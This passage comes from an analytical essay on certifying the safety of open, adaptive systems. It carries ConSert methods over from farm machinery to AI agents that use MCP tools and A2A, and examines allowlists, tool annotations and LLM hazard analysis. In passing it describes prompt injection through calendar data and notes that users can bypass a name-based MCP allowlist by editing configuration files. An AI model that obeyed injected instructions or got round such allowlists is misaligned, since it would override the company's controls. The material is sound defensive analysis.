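A safety case at runtime lets the machine change in more ways than a certificate could list. In the version Trapp describes, engineers prepare alternative arguments and attach executable checks to the evidence. After each change, the system repeats the checks, and if they fail, it returns to its previous safe state. People still have to choose adequate checks, but they no longer approve each configuration.

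At the next level, software would also choose the checks. Engineers would then have to show that the testing software gives correct results, which Trapp thinks is sometimes harder than proving that the tested system is safe. Trapp also discusses analysing safety at runtime with fault trees, which are diagrams that show which combinations of faults lead to a hazard. When the farmer replaces a component, the software replaces that component's part of the tree, recalculates the combinations and checks that each has a suitable countermeasure. For instance, a watchdog timer is a suitable countermeasure for late signals but not for wrong values. This method could handle a new component, provided that the component comes with its own part of the tree and uses the common classification of failures.

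None of this is enough for a partner of an entirely new kind. *B-space* (Schneider and Trapp, 2018) says that if previously unknown systems can join and collaborate in new ways, the hazards of that collaboration have to be analysed at runtime. As of 2015, Trapp had found no significant research results on this. Schneider and Trapp add a last step beyond runtime hazard analysis, a fully automated safety process that might use artificial intelligence for the reasoning. They call this step provocative and seemingly far-fetched, a vision rather than a research goal. It is less remote now that language models can draft a hazard analysis, but a draft is not yet a reason to rely on the result. Trapp also expects authorities to be less willing to accept a method the more responsibility it gives to the system, though this is an estimate made without practical experience.

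Researchers disagree about where on the ladder to stop. Trapp sees certificates as the most promising first step because they leave most of the responsibility with human experts. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), Wei, Kelly and colleagues agree that testing and hazard analysis at runtime are unrealistic, but consider certificates insufficient. They think a system should be able to inspect the argument behind another system's guarantees before deciding whether interaction is safe. This would help only if the software could judge the argument, and Trapp points out that the meaning of most safety cases is in informal text that software can hardly interpret. Manufacturers would also have to disclose more, since a certificate contains nothing about how they built the product. Trapp proposes a compromise that seems more practical, in which a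 component may use a safety case internally but presents only a certificate to its partners.

### Digital Dependability Identities

A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is a modular, digital assurance case that accompanies a component throughout its life. It contains the component's guarantees, its demands on other systems, and the analyses and test results that support the guarantees. Current practice lacks formal links between the safety argument and this evidence, which Reich and colleagues see as a basic weakness. A DDI links guarantees to their supporting evidence, such as fault trees, so software can find which guarantees are affected when an engineer revises a tree.

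Schneider and Trapp call the DDI "living" because engineers create it during design, issue it with the product and maintain it for as long as the product exists. The European research project DEIS developed a common format for DDIs, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel, so that a supplier can pass a DDI to a manufacturer, who combines it with others into a DDI for the larger system.

The full record is mainly for engineers. For use in the field, Reich and colleagues reduce it to what the machine needs to monitor its situation and react safely, and express this in ConSerts. An assessor certifies this content in advance. For two trucks in a platoon, the design-time DDI includes the hazard analysis of the pair, which assigns the safe distance to ASIL D, the strictest integrity level for cars. The runtime DDIs carry only the resulting guarantees, demands and checks. Any change to the trucks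 that would need renewed approval with ConSerts alone therefore still needs it, and a newcomer must bring its own compatible DDI.

In Wei and colleagues' more ambitious arrangement, the machine uses the assurance case while it runs. Sensor data update the models that serve as evidence, and an algorithm periodically re-evaluates the case to determine whether the system may continue. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) similarly combines an analysis made in advance with evidence from operation to recommend actions that keep a platoon close to its safe states. It illustrates the concept with an abstract example, not a road trial.

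### Assurance cases that software completes

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method in which engineers write an assurance case with gaps that software later fills. A controller monitors a system and changes its configuration when conditions change. Before deployment, the engineers verify the controller with UPPAAL, a program that examines the possible states of a formal model. They leave open the parts of the case that depend on the configuration. At runtime, another program, PRISM, calculates how well the possible configurations would perform. The controller selects one that meets the requirements, and the calculation is added to the case as the missing evidence.

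One of their two test systems is an underwater vehicle that collects ocean data. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. The controller can switch sensors on or off and change the speed. To use invented sensor values, suppose one sensor takes 5 measurements a second, 90 percent of them are accurate, and each measurement uses 3 joules. At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds and takes 25 measurements, about 22 of them accurate, for 75 joules. If the sensor slows to 3 measurements a second, only 13 or 14 are accurate. The controller can then reduce the speed to 1 m/s, at which the vehicle takes 30 measurements, about 27 of them accurate, for 90 joules. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop.

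The other system trades currencies for customers of a European brokerage and is closer to the office assistant. The controller chooses among third-party services for tasks such as watching the market, analysing prices and placing orders. Each run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, and the services may take no more than 5 seconds in total. If a run uses three services that each succeed 97 percent of the time, independently, its probability of success is 0.97³ ≈ 0.91. If one service drops to 95 percent, the run's probability falls to about 0.89 and the controller has to look for a replacement. If it finds none within 2 seconds, it skips the order so that the system does not trade on incorrect or outdated data.

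Calinescu and colleagues produced the adaptive software and generated its assurance cases in both domains. The systems were proofs of concept, and the method assumes that the requirements and the system under control are already correct. It also depends on accurate figures for each service. Within these limits, a new provider can replace an old one without human approval, as long as it offers one of the services in the model. But the controller compares providers only on what the requirements mention, so a price analysis service that passed on customers' data could still meet every requirement.

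### Simplex and shields

Engineers can also prevent a largely unverified component from doing harm. In the Simplex pattern, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A switch transfers control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

Suppose a complex program steers a tractor at 12 km/h, or 3.33 m/s, towards a ditch. A simple controller can only brake, at 2 m/s², and takes over after a delay of up to 0.3 seconds. The tractor travels up to 1 metre during the delay and another 3.33² / (2 × 2) ≈ 2.8 metres while braking, so the switch to the simple controller must begin at least 3.8 metres before the ditch. Engineers can replace the complex program without changing this calculation, but a new component that changes the machine under control can invalidate it. If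 the farmer couples a heavy baler that halves the braking rate, the tractor needs 6.6 metres to stop, and a switch set for 3.8 metres acts too late.

A shield corrects individual actions instead of handing over control. Engineers supply a safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond. Software calculates the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep the rule whatever the environment does. Rushby describes this kind of calculation, used in controller synthesis, as a game against the environment, and notes that the search can take a lot of computation. While the system runs, the shield lets an action through if the next state is in the safe set, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. Engineers have to trust the rule, the model of the environment and the shield, but not the program that proposes the actions.

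A related device, the safety bag, monitors a function and intervenes when it detects an anomaly. According to Trapp, a component would need no further assurance if a safety bag could handle all its dangerous failures. But in 2014, Trapp and Schneider found that such approaches still had very limited effectiveness in practice. Intervening can also be more dangerous than not intervening. Rushby describes a 1997 incident in which the displays of an American Airlines Airbus went blank while the pilots were trying to regain control. Software had reset the displays because it rejected a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible.

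A more intelligent override might have recognised the situation, but it would have been harder to verify. Fraunhofer researchers have argued for both intelligent and simple safety mechanisms. *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (Fraunhofer, 2023) argues that intelligent functions need intelligent safety mechanisms. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a layered arrangement for systems with machine learning. A simple, conventional supervisor can serve as the last line of defence, while more sophisticated supervisors, which may use machine learning themselves, ideally keep it from having to act. The safety argument then depends on the simple supervisor, and mistakes by the others mostly reduce performance.

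### Certifying a composition or constraining it

ConSerts, and DDIs that use them, certify a composition if every component takes part in the scheme. A runtime safety case can do the same if its argument covers the partner. ENTRUST also certifies each new configuration, but only for a system whose owner has set requirements for the whole, so there is still an integrator. Rushby's proposal includes checking published models against each other, which can support a claim about the combination, and a monitor that blocks forbidden messages, which only constrains what happens within it.

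Simplex and shields also only constrain, but they have the advantage that the partner does not have to cooperate. The office assistant's host could refuse any payment that would bring the total above 600 euros, even if the travel agent had no certificate. But the host could not refuse a payment that the travel agent makes through its own payment service, because that payment does not pass through the host.

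## What must be known in advance

Somebody would have to certify the combination of assistant, travel agent and payment service to cover the payments that the travel agent makes by itself. With ConSerts, engineers do most of that work before the programs connect, so they must already know a good deal about partner programs they have never seen. Conventional certification assumes that the whole system is known, and ConSerts relax that assumption without removing it.

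### Closed and open ecosystems

The developers of ConSerts distinguish three degrees of openness. A closed system has an integrator who guarantees its safety, and its structure never changes beyond the configurations that the assessor considered. The tractor and the baler are each closed systems on their own. In a closed ecosystem, the partners are unknown in advance, but they all follow the same rules, and people know at least in outline how they can work together. The baler's manufacturer does not know which tractor the farmer owns, but does know what kinds of command a tractor can accept. In an open ecosystem, where for instance machines from different industries join up as the need arises, nobody can predict even which types of system will interact or how, so common safety rules are hardly possible.

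According to their developers, ConSerts mostly suit closed ecosystems and adaptation that engineers have prepared in advance. To explain this limit, Trapp distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Whether a tractor will offer speed control at AgPL c or AgPL d is a known unknown, so a certificate can contain a guarantee for each case. An unknown unknown is a situation nobody anticipated, such as a baler working with a drone. Somebody would have to go back to the safety case behind the certificate to extend it to the drone, but the baler in the field carries only the certificate.

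How the systems can be checked also depends on when they connect. The tractor and baler connect before operation, while they stand still. The software therefore has time for its checks, and the farmer can carry out and confirm some of them by hand without being a safety expert. Cars that negotiate the right of way at a crossroads connect during operation and cannot stop for an analysis, so the checks have to finish within a fixed time and without the driver's help.

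The office assistant also integrates during operation, because it looks for a travel agent in the middle of the job. Its deadlines are looser than the cars'. The train will probably still have seats in ten minutes, so the host can delay the task until a check has finished or the employee has answered a question. But by then the supplier has received an email and agreed to a date, and stopping the job does not undo that. The employee who approves a travel agent with a click also sees much less of it than a farmer sees of a baler.

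### Five premises

A certificate written in advance can cover an unfamiliar partner only if five premises hold. Some are explicit in Trapp's account, and the others follow from how ConSerts work.

1. The kinds of service are fixed.
2. The failures that a component may guarantee to avoid have agreed names.
3. People can list the hazards of each kind of collaboration.
4. Components affect each other only through declared interfaces.
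5. A certified component remains the component that the assessor examined.

### Services and the names of their failures

Trapp considers it reasonable to assume that a catalogue of service types exists, because machines need something like one to connect at all. This is true of tractors, which cannot carry out a baler's command unless the manufacturers have agreed on what it means. Safety engineers can then use the same agreement.

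Agents can connect without a shared service type, because a language model can use a tool after reading a description of it, even if the developers on the two sides never agreed on a type. Ghumare lists the lack of semantics for skills among the gaps in A2A v1.0. A skill consists of a name, tags and examples, so matching a task to an agent requires either a call to a model or a routing table written by the developer. Suppose one travel agent lists the skill "business travel" and another lists "trip planning". Neither name shows whether the agent only suggests a train or also buys the ticket. The matching rules for ConSerts require identical service types, but here the software has only two phrases to compare.

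Even a precise definition of a tool does not determine what it will be used for. The engineers of the baling application decided during development what it would use speed control for, but the office assistant's model decides how to use its tools during the job. It can use the email tool to suggest a date to the supplier, ask a hotel to hold a room at the company's expense, or send somebody the whole calendar. *ARGOS* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots that take instructions in everyday language. Existing methods of automated hazard analysis start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", but the robot's behaviour, and therefore the risk, depends on what a user asks for.

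The guide words for failures would work nearly as well for a payment service as for a hydraulic valve. Omission means an authorised payment does not arrive, and commission means the service makes a payment nobody authorised. The sum can also be wrong, or the payment can arrive after the reservation has lapsed. An industry could standardise these names and even set the tolerance for a wrong sum at zero.

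The email tool is a harder case. Software can detect that a message was not sent, but it has no specification for detecting that a sent message was unwise, because the model wrote the text for the occasion. A numerical tolerance, which can work for an acceleration command, can't separate a friendly reply about a hotel's price from a binding acceptance of it. An industry could still define a safety property such as "the message contains no confidential calendar entry", but checking it would require judging what the message means.

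### Listing the hazards

Implements interact with tractors in a limited number of known ways, so a baler's engineers can analyse baling with any tractor that offers the standard services. An AI agent's model, however, combines tools as it runs. With 20 tools, it can make any of 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five calls, not counting differences in what it writes into each call.

Engineers can avoid examining all of these sequences by starting from the possible losses, such as overspending or a leak of confidential data, and asking which actions can contribute to them. A spending limit of 600 euros applies whatever the order of the calls. For agents, this is probably the best defence of the premise, and it may be sufficient for a small set of well-understood tools.

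A certificate that limits spending depends on knowing which actions cost money. A hotel room with free cancellation until Thursday costs nothing when the travel agent books it, but costs the full price on Friday. An email that accepts a cancellation fee creates a debt without any call to a payment tool. Both cases are obvious once somebody has mentioned them, but it is hard to think of all such cases beforehand for partners whose services have no fixed types.

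### Hidden connections and silent changes

Declared interfaces do not capture everything in embedded systems either. According to Trapp, software modules on the same computer usually depend on each other closely, and sharing its resources is enough to create a dependency that matters for safety. Integrating them may require additional evidence or even a safety case for the combination. The tractor and baler also affect each other mechanically. For example, a heavy baler can lengthen the braking distance. Engineers can deal with such connections because there are fairly few of them and they follow known physics.

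An agent's model reads everything its tools return, so a calendar entry can change a payment even though no interface connects the calendar server to the payment service. This can happen by accident, if an old entry contains the note "first class only", or through prompt injection, where someone has placed an instruction in the data. In a dependency matrix for the agent, every action would depend on every source the model had read so far, so two actions in the same conversation would hardly ever pass the check for independence.

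The remaining premise, in Trapp's model, is that a system adapts only by switching between configurations that assessors have approved. A tractor manufacturer that wants to change the software further can have the new version assessed before releasing it.

The travel agent's operator can replace the language model, its instructions or the payment service without changing the agent card. Pinning a version, which means fixing the exact release in use, helps with software that the company runs itself but not with a service whose inner workings it cannot see. Even an unchanged language model may respond differently to the same request, so an assessor would have to certify a range of behaviour, possibly from only a sample of it.

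### Lists of approved partners

The simplest way to limit in advance which systems an agent can work with is to list the partners it may use. Schneider and colleagues proposed a related idea for embedded systems, a central registry of the Digital Dependability Identities of systems already in the field. The manufacturer of a new product could use the registry to check whether the product would work dependably with those systems.

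Companies now do something similar with MCP servers, though usually with far less information about each one. GitHub lets administrators connect its coding assistant, Copilot, to a company-managed registry of servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a registry-only policy under which the code editor VS Code blocks at runtime any server outside the registry. At that time, another editor, Visual Studio, could display the registry but still ran every server. GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026) announced the same control for the command-line version of Copilot. The setting is coarse, with two options, "Allow all" and "Registry only".

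According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, the check compares only a server's name or ID, and users can get around it by editing configuration files. GitHub recommends a stricter method that compares web addresses and that users cannot override on their own computers. But the software at an address may have changed since somebody approved it.

A registry is still important because it lets the company know the possible partners again and take on part of the integrator's role. With 30 approved servers, an assessor could examine each one, but assessing them together would still be a lot of work because they form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The registry also doesn't restrict how the servers are used, so an approved email server will send whatever message the model writes.

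However, the assistant can no longer find a travel agent by itself, so the employee has to book the trip or wait until somebody approves a suitable agent. If a company's staff travel often, one approved travel agent may be enough, so the loss could be small. The loss is larger for rare tasks, where searching an open network is most useful.

### Shared vocabularies

A shared vocabulary, or ontology, would fix the names of what partners do while leaving the choice of partners open. In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*, Muscariello, Pandey and Polic (2025) describe a distributed directory that uses such a vocabulary to classify agents by skill, by domain (such as healthcare or retail finance) and by feature. Each skill has a path-like name, such as `nlp.summarization.abstractive` for summarising a text in new words. Its definition has a version number, whose first part goes up only when the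 meaning changes incompatibly. A client searching for an agent must name a skill and can then narrow the results by domain and feature.

This partly provides fixed kinds of service. Two travel agents that used the same version of the same skill would at least refer to the same definition. Muscariello and colleagues aim for a hierarchy of no more than four levels, because a deeper one would leave many branches nearly empty and make searches harder. Trapp describes a similar trade-off for failure types at runtime. More detailed types allow better checks but leave the system less freedom to adapt.

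Several organisations may add their own branches to the vocabulary, and clients treat branches they do not know as opaque, so the directory can grow without breaking older software. However, a host that meets an unfamiliar skill can store its name but cannot tell what the skill involves, so the problem of the open ecosystem remains.

The directory is designed for finding agents, so if the index for a requested domain is missing, the search continues without that restriction. This is sensible for a search engine, because a few unsuitable results do little harm. A ConSert, however, must count missing information against the guarantee. The directory's vocabulary also mainly describes what an agent can do. One example feature is a label for a passed safety evaluation, but a single label does not list the failures that the agent avoids.

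*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a registry that controls admission and provides a vocabulary for classifying accepted tools and agents by the domain they are authorised for. It contrasts this with directories that start from finding agents at scale. The registry would narrow the range of partners as well as name their services, but it would exclude any that have not gone through admission.

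### Profiles for one industry

The closest counterpart to the farm machinery standard comes from telecommunications. TM Forum, an industry association, supports A2A-T, an extension of A2A. Verdict reports that the beta version of A2A-T appeared on 6 February 2026. According to TM Forum, the extension addresses the problem that agents from different vendors cannot reliably share operational meaning in live networks. Under the scheme in TM Forum's *Agent fabric*, each task belongs to a listed scenario and uses the industry's common vocabulary, so the type of request is fixed before any agent acts on it. Agents from seven vendors worked together in three scenarios: repairing faults that affect both the radio and the transport network, handling business customers' complaints about breached service agreements, and setting up new services for business customers.

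For these scenarios, engineers could follow the baler's engineers by asking what happens if an agent restarts a healthy transmitter, or restarts two neighbouring ones at once, and turning the answers into standard safety properties. TM Forum's project includes governance, auditing and explanations of decisions, which would help, but the hazard analysis is a separate job. This approach limits flexibility, because a task outside the listed scenarios has no type, and companies must agree before a scenario can be added.

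Shopify and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardises how agents shop with merchants, a field closer to the supplier visit. Universal Commerce Protocol lists three stable versions dated between January and April 2026 and announces an expansion to lodging and food, with detailed specifications still to come. A lodging profile could define what it means to reserve, change, cancel and pay for a room, and engineers could then name the ways each step can fail.

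Commerce is more varied than baling, however. Handa (2026) writes in slides on UCP, "One protocol cannot force one workflow." Merchants therefore declare which capabilities they support. According to Shopify, these can include merchants' own functions, which agents discover and negotiate. Each such function makes the ecosystem slightly more open. A certificate could cover only the standard functions, but then the assistant could not use a hotel's special cancellation offer under the certificate, even if it was the best available.

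*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) shows how much can be specified in advance in fields that already have detailed written rules. It defines an operational envelope consisting of the permitted actions Π, the domains Σ, the safety properties Φ, the regulations Γ and the degree of autonomy Λ. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction and file a report but not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer about the report. A run stays within the envelope if every action belongs to Π, every step stays within Σ, and all the properties in Φ and rules in Γ hold throughout.

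Software then derives test scenarios from a formal description of the industry, and the agent receives a certificate marked "approved", "conditional" or "rejected". In a pilot covering banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios built around invented users. It also covered more than prompting a language model directly, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements therefore had no matching test, even though the regulations were written down and the permitted actions fit on one line.

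In one of their cases, an agent being tested at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation caught the error, but a list of services, failure names and hazards drawn up in advance might well have included "missed match" without anyone suspecting a detail as small as the accents.

### Hazard analysis by a language model

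All of these measures narrow the range of partners or tasks. The alternative is to leave both unrestricted and have a language model analyse the hazards of each new collaboration as it arises. The host would give the model descriptions of the assistant, the travel agent and the job, and ask what could go wrong. This would preserve the most flexibility, and models can already produce hazard analyses that read well.

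*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses written by certified engineers in the car industry. It tested nine models on 1,000 of these and used others as prompt examples. Every case concerned the same malfunction, unwanted torque from the drive. Given the malfunction and the driving situation, the models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk. They also had to rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the injury would be and whether the driver could prevent it. A table in the standard converts these three ratings into the integrity level.

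The models nearly always named the right people, but none scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the engineers' chain of causes. The best score for the safety integrity level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare and common levels equally. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to judge that no safety integrity level was necessary when the engineers had assigned one. The share of such cases rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to exploring hazards and supporting documentation than to assessing risk on their own.

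Newer models may do better, but the test was in some ways easier than the task at runtime. The models did not have to discover the malfunction, and they worked in a field with a standard, a fixed rating scheme and past analyses to use as examples, none of which exist for a new combination of agents.

Even a more accurate model would not settle whether the analysis can be trusted. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a tool of this kind is itself relevant to safety. It can cite a standard that does not exist or produce a requirement too vague to test, and a tampered description of the system can steer its results. They built a tool around an established method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it happens at all, because of its timing or because of its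 duration. To keep the model from forgetting one of these types, ordinary software creates four empty slots for every action, and the model must fill each one or justify leaving it out.

However, the model supplies the list of actions. Suppose it lists three for the office assistant (reading the calendar, sending an email, handing over a task) and two for the travel agent (choosing a train, booking it). The software then creates 5 × 4 = 20 slots. If the model has no information about the payment service, which can charge and refund money, the analysis lacks another eight slots but still looks complete. The results also depend on the model's strength. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models found all eight target governance principles, and a weaker pair found three.

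Trapp points out that a new hazard leads to a new safety goal, for which no argument exists yet. After finding the hazard, the system would also have to devise countermeasures, produce evidence that they work, and revise every part of the safety case that the new goal affects.

A more modest use seems defensible, in which the host lets the model's analysis withdraw permissions but never grant them. A false alarm would inconvenience the employee, and if the analysis missed a hazard, the host would still apply the limits that people had set beforehand. For instance, if the analysis showed that a second booking request could lead to a double payment, the host would hold the request back. The analysis could not identify a risk from the travel agent's payment service unless the descriptions the model received mentioned such a service.

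## What tools and agents declare about themselves

Nearly all the information available to a host before it uses an unfamiliar tool or agent was written by the provider. That alone does not disqualify the information, since a tractor's manufacturer also writes the guarantees in the tractor's ConSert. Whether a self-description could serve as a guarantee depends on what it covers, who checks it and how often it is right.

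### Four hints about a tool

An MCP server can annotate each of its tools with a display title and four yes-or-no labels about the tool's behaviour. The labels date from March 2025, and *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which lists what is new in the July 2026 version, does not mention them. The definitions in the table follow the reference for the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

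| Hint | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things (if false, it only adds) | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

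The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a host should assume that a tool without annotations may delete things, have a new effect each time it is called, and contact the outside world.

In the office assistant's case, the calendar lookup tool would be read-only and closed-world, and the email tool would be neither. The email tool's `destructiveHint` could still truthfully be false, because sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing. The same is true of a payment tool, since a payment adds a transaction. The email and payment tools could therefore have identical hints, although only the payment tool spends the company's money. No combination of the four hints can express a sum of money or the confidentiality of data, and the main hazards of the supplier visit depend on these.

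Even "read-only" is open to interpretation. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page for C# developers, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system. A weather tool that records which cities people ask about does not meet this definition, but its developer might well label it read-only.

Under the current specification, hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Under the 2025 reference, hosts are never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each host decides which servers to trust. According to a March 2026 blog post by Model Context Protocol, most hosts trust a server if the user installed it.

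### The agent card

The operator of an A2A agent publishes the agent's card as a structured file that software can read. The table uses invented values to show what the travel agent's card might contain under version 1.0 of the protocol.

| Part of the card | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Name, description, version | "Trip Desk", "Plans and books business travel", 3.2 |
| Provider | The operating company and its website |
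| Interfaces | The web address, and the form of A2A used there |
| Capabilities | Can send progress updates; supports no extensions |
| Security | The client must log in with an access token |
| Default formats | Accepts text, returns text and PDF files |
| Skills | One entry for each kind of task |
| Signatures (optional) | Show who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since |

Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The operator can also add example requests and list formats and login requirements specific to that skill. One of the travel agent's skills might be named "Book business travel", with the description "Finds and books trains and hotels", the tags "train" and "hotel", and the example "Two nights in Lyon for under 400 euros".

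The host can automatically compare formats and login methods, but not skills, which are text descriptions of what the agent can do when things go well. The example request suggests that the agent understands a spending limit, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within one. The card has no field for the failures an agent avoids, or even an equivalent of MCP's read-only and destructive hints.

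Agent cards and MCP tools could technically carry a guarantee. An agent card can list extensions, each identified by a web address and with its own parameters, so an industry could define one that contains safety properties in an agreed vocabulary. MCP tools have a similar space for additional data, under keys that any organisation can define. Ordinary hosts would ignore an unfamiliar key, however, so organisations would still have to agree on the keys and their meanings first.

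### A hint beside a guarantee

A hint can look like a guarantee because both can rule out a kind of behaviour, as in "this tool changes nothing" and "this tractor never accelerates without a command". The table compares a calendar tool's read-only hint with the tractor's guarantee.

| | Read-only hint | Guarantee in a ConSert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | The server's developer or operator | The manufacturer together with an assessor |
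| Scrutiny before issue | None required | An assessor reviews the safety case and its evidence |
| Vocabulary | The same four labels for every tool | A catalogue of services, failure modes and tolerances for one industry |
| Integrity level | None | For example AgPL d |
| Conditions | None, as one value covers every call | For example, both speed sensors work |
| If it is false | The protocol provides no penalty, and a host that believed it may skip a confirmation | The safety case is wrong, and the manufacturer is responsible |

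Without an integrity level, a host cannot distinguish a hint backed by a month of testing from one that a developer typed in without much thought, because both have the value "true".

The missing conditions matter because a tool's behaviour often depends on how it is set up. A calendar server might be unable to change anything as long as the company gives it a read-only password. A ConSert could guarantee "no change to the calendar" with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂, where x₁ means that the password is read-only and x₂ means that the server runs the version the assessor examined. If an administrator later replaced the password with one that permits writing, the guarantee would lapse, but a read-only hint would stay in place.

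### The value of a flag that nobody can trust

Model Context Protocol recounts that, during the review of the original MCP proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if one could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag that it knows to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal according to Dumbris (2026) in *MCP Tool Annotations*, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, makes distrust the default and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

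A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the annotations and can base rules on the hints, for example that destructive tools always need approval. Software that enforces such rules can also combine hints with other information, so that a single wrong hint does less harm. But this argument for the hints applies only to partners the company already knows. For a stranger's tool, Spahr-Summers's objection seems right, at least for the read-only hint. That hint's main use is to let the host skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the hint is true, as the maintainers concede in their post.

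They propose separating hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they regard it as really a contract and want it enforced by the login system, the network connection or the environment in which the tool runs. For instance, a company that wants to make sure a tool cannot send data out should block the tool's network access rather than rely on a label.

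This is good advice for software that the company runs itself, but a ConSert guarantee is neither a hint nor a contract in the maintainers' sense. It is useful only if it is true, but the certificate doesn't enforce it. The tractor's engineers built the function that prevents unintended acceleration, and the certificate gives the baler's software evidence that an assessor has checked their work. The office assistant's host needs similar evidence about the travel agent, because it shouldn't trust a hint and can't enforce a contract on another company's computers.

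### Declared and actual behaviour

If the hints were nearly always present and correct, a host might reasonably rely on them anyway. Researchers measured both in 2026, though presence is easier to measure. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers. They found at least one hint on 74 percent of the tools, but the figure drops to 52.8 percent without a single publisher that accounts for 45 percent of the tools and sets all four hints on each.

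Annotations were less common in other samples. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers. Only 195 started, and 58.8 percent of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Developers seem to decide once for the whole server, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had them on no tools, and none had them on only some. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18 percent, had annotations.

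Trofimov and Novikov found that warnings are rarer still, with just 3.1 percent of all tools declaring a destructive operation. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8 percent of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any tools or read their code, so the low figure could mean that few tools are destructive or that few developers declare it.

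Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, provide evidence for the latter. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and looked for tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70 percent of these tools have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step of their own, and that another 20 percent have the annotation but no confirmation step. The split between these two groups is uncertain (the range for the first is 43 to 88 percent), but their combined share of 90 percent is much less so.

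Yao and colleagues also paired 269 of the destructive tools with 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits. In 5.4 percent of the pairs, the tool had no confirmation step and declared itself read-only or non-destructive. With the destructive tools that their search program had missed, the share is at least 10.6 percent. These two shares are the closest figures to a rate of false reassurance, but they are probably too high. Language models classified the tools, and a check by two people suggested that the models had counted some reversible actions as destructive. Yao and colleagues also define "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does. They count a tool that sends emails as destructive, but its developer can truthfully declare that it only adds things.

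Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' code with the plain-language descriptions that a model reads when choosing a tool. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. A language model judged each pair twice, prompted once to confirm a match and once to look for a mismatch. If the two judgements differed, a further prompt resolved the disagreement.

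Of all the tools, 1,907 (9.93 percent) were judged inconsistent, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one of them. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no usable description to compare, the share is 11.2 percent. Shi and colleagues examined 400 of the verdicts by hand. Of 200 tools judged inconsistent, 8 were consistent, and of 200 judged consistent, 5 were inconsistent. If these error rates held for every tool checked, the true share would be about 13 percent. The estimate is higher because far more tools were judged consistent than inconsistent, so even a small error rate among them adds many inconsistent tools.

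Most of the mismatches are not hidden dangers. The most common type, at 35.4 percent of cases, is a description that overstates what the code can do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, make up 24.8 percent. But some cases are exactly what a safety certificate should rule out. One tool submits orders to a currency exchange without asking the user, although its description says the user must approve each order first. Another is described as converting a "local" PDF file, but its code uploads the file to an outside service.

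An error rate of around 10 percent would be far too high for a certificate. If each of five tools in a session independently had a 0.9 chance of being described accurately, the chance that all five descriptions were accurate would be only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. But the errors cluster, and 8.27 percent of the servers account for 60.3 percent of the inconsistent tools, so choosing servers carefully would help a good deal.

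The researchers could read the code of all these tools, but an A2A client could test the travel agent's card only against the agent's behaviour.

### Believing only the warnings

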